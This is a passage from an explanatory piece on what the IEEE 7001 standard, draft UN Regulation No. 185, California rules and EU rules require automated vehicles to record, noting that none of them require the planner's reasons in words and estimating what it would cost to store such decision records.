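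The final version, IEEE 7001-2021, also has five levels for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, which a user manual could achieve, so compliance alone doesn't show that a log contains reasons. Maintenance staff are not one of the five groups, although Winfield and colleagues expect maintainers to be among those who apply the standard.

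International law is about to require more recording. A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent one part of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. They have six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object.

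The UN rules include a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists two kinds of data:

- time-stamped events, such as switching the ADS on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and falling back to a safe stop;
- continuous data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a trigger such as a collision.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, also lists severe faults in the automated driving system (ADS), its sensors or the vehicle. In April 2026 the responsible working group agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, draft guidance would make the data retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. This should help independent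 workshops.

The stop behind the van might leave no trace in such a recorder, because the ADS stayed on within its design conditions and there was no fallback or collision. California's rules have a similar gap. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores the status and operation of the sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision.

In the EU, the approval regulation requires manufacturers to describe the system's architecture, how it handles failures and when it requests help from a remote operator. This documentation explains the system's design rather than why a vehicle made a particular stop. Separate EU rules for crash recorders require the recorder to store a sensor's failure state if a failure had put the sensor out of action. A camera with mud on its lens would probably still count as operational.

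The UN, EU and Californian recording requirements described here do not include reasons in words. A developer that wants technicians to have the planner's reasons must therefore store them voluntarily, which adds storage costs. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that rules requiring non-essential data could raise these costs needlessly.

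The decision records are small. If each is two kilobytes, a shift's 288,000 records would take up 576 megabytes, whereas Volvo's trucks can produce gigabytes of raw data in a few minutes. A taxi could save a record only when its decision or reason changes. It could also keep the images from any stop longer than a minute until the period for complaints has passed, so the technician would still have the pictures of the van.
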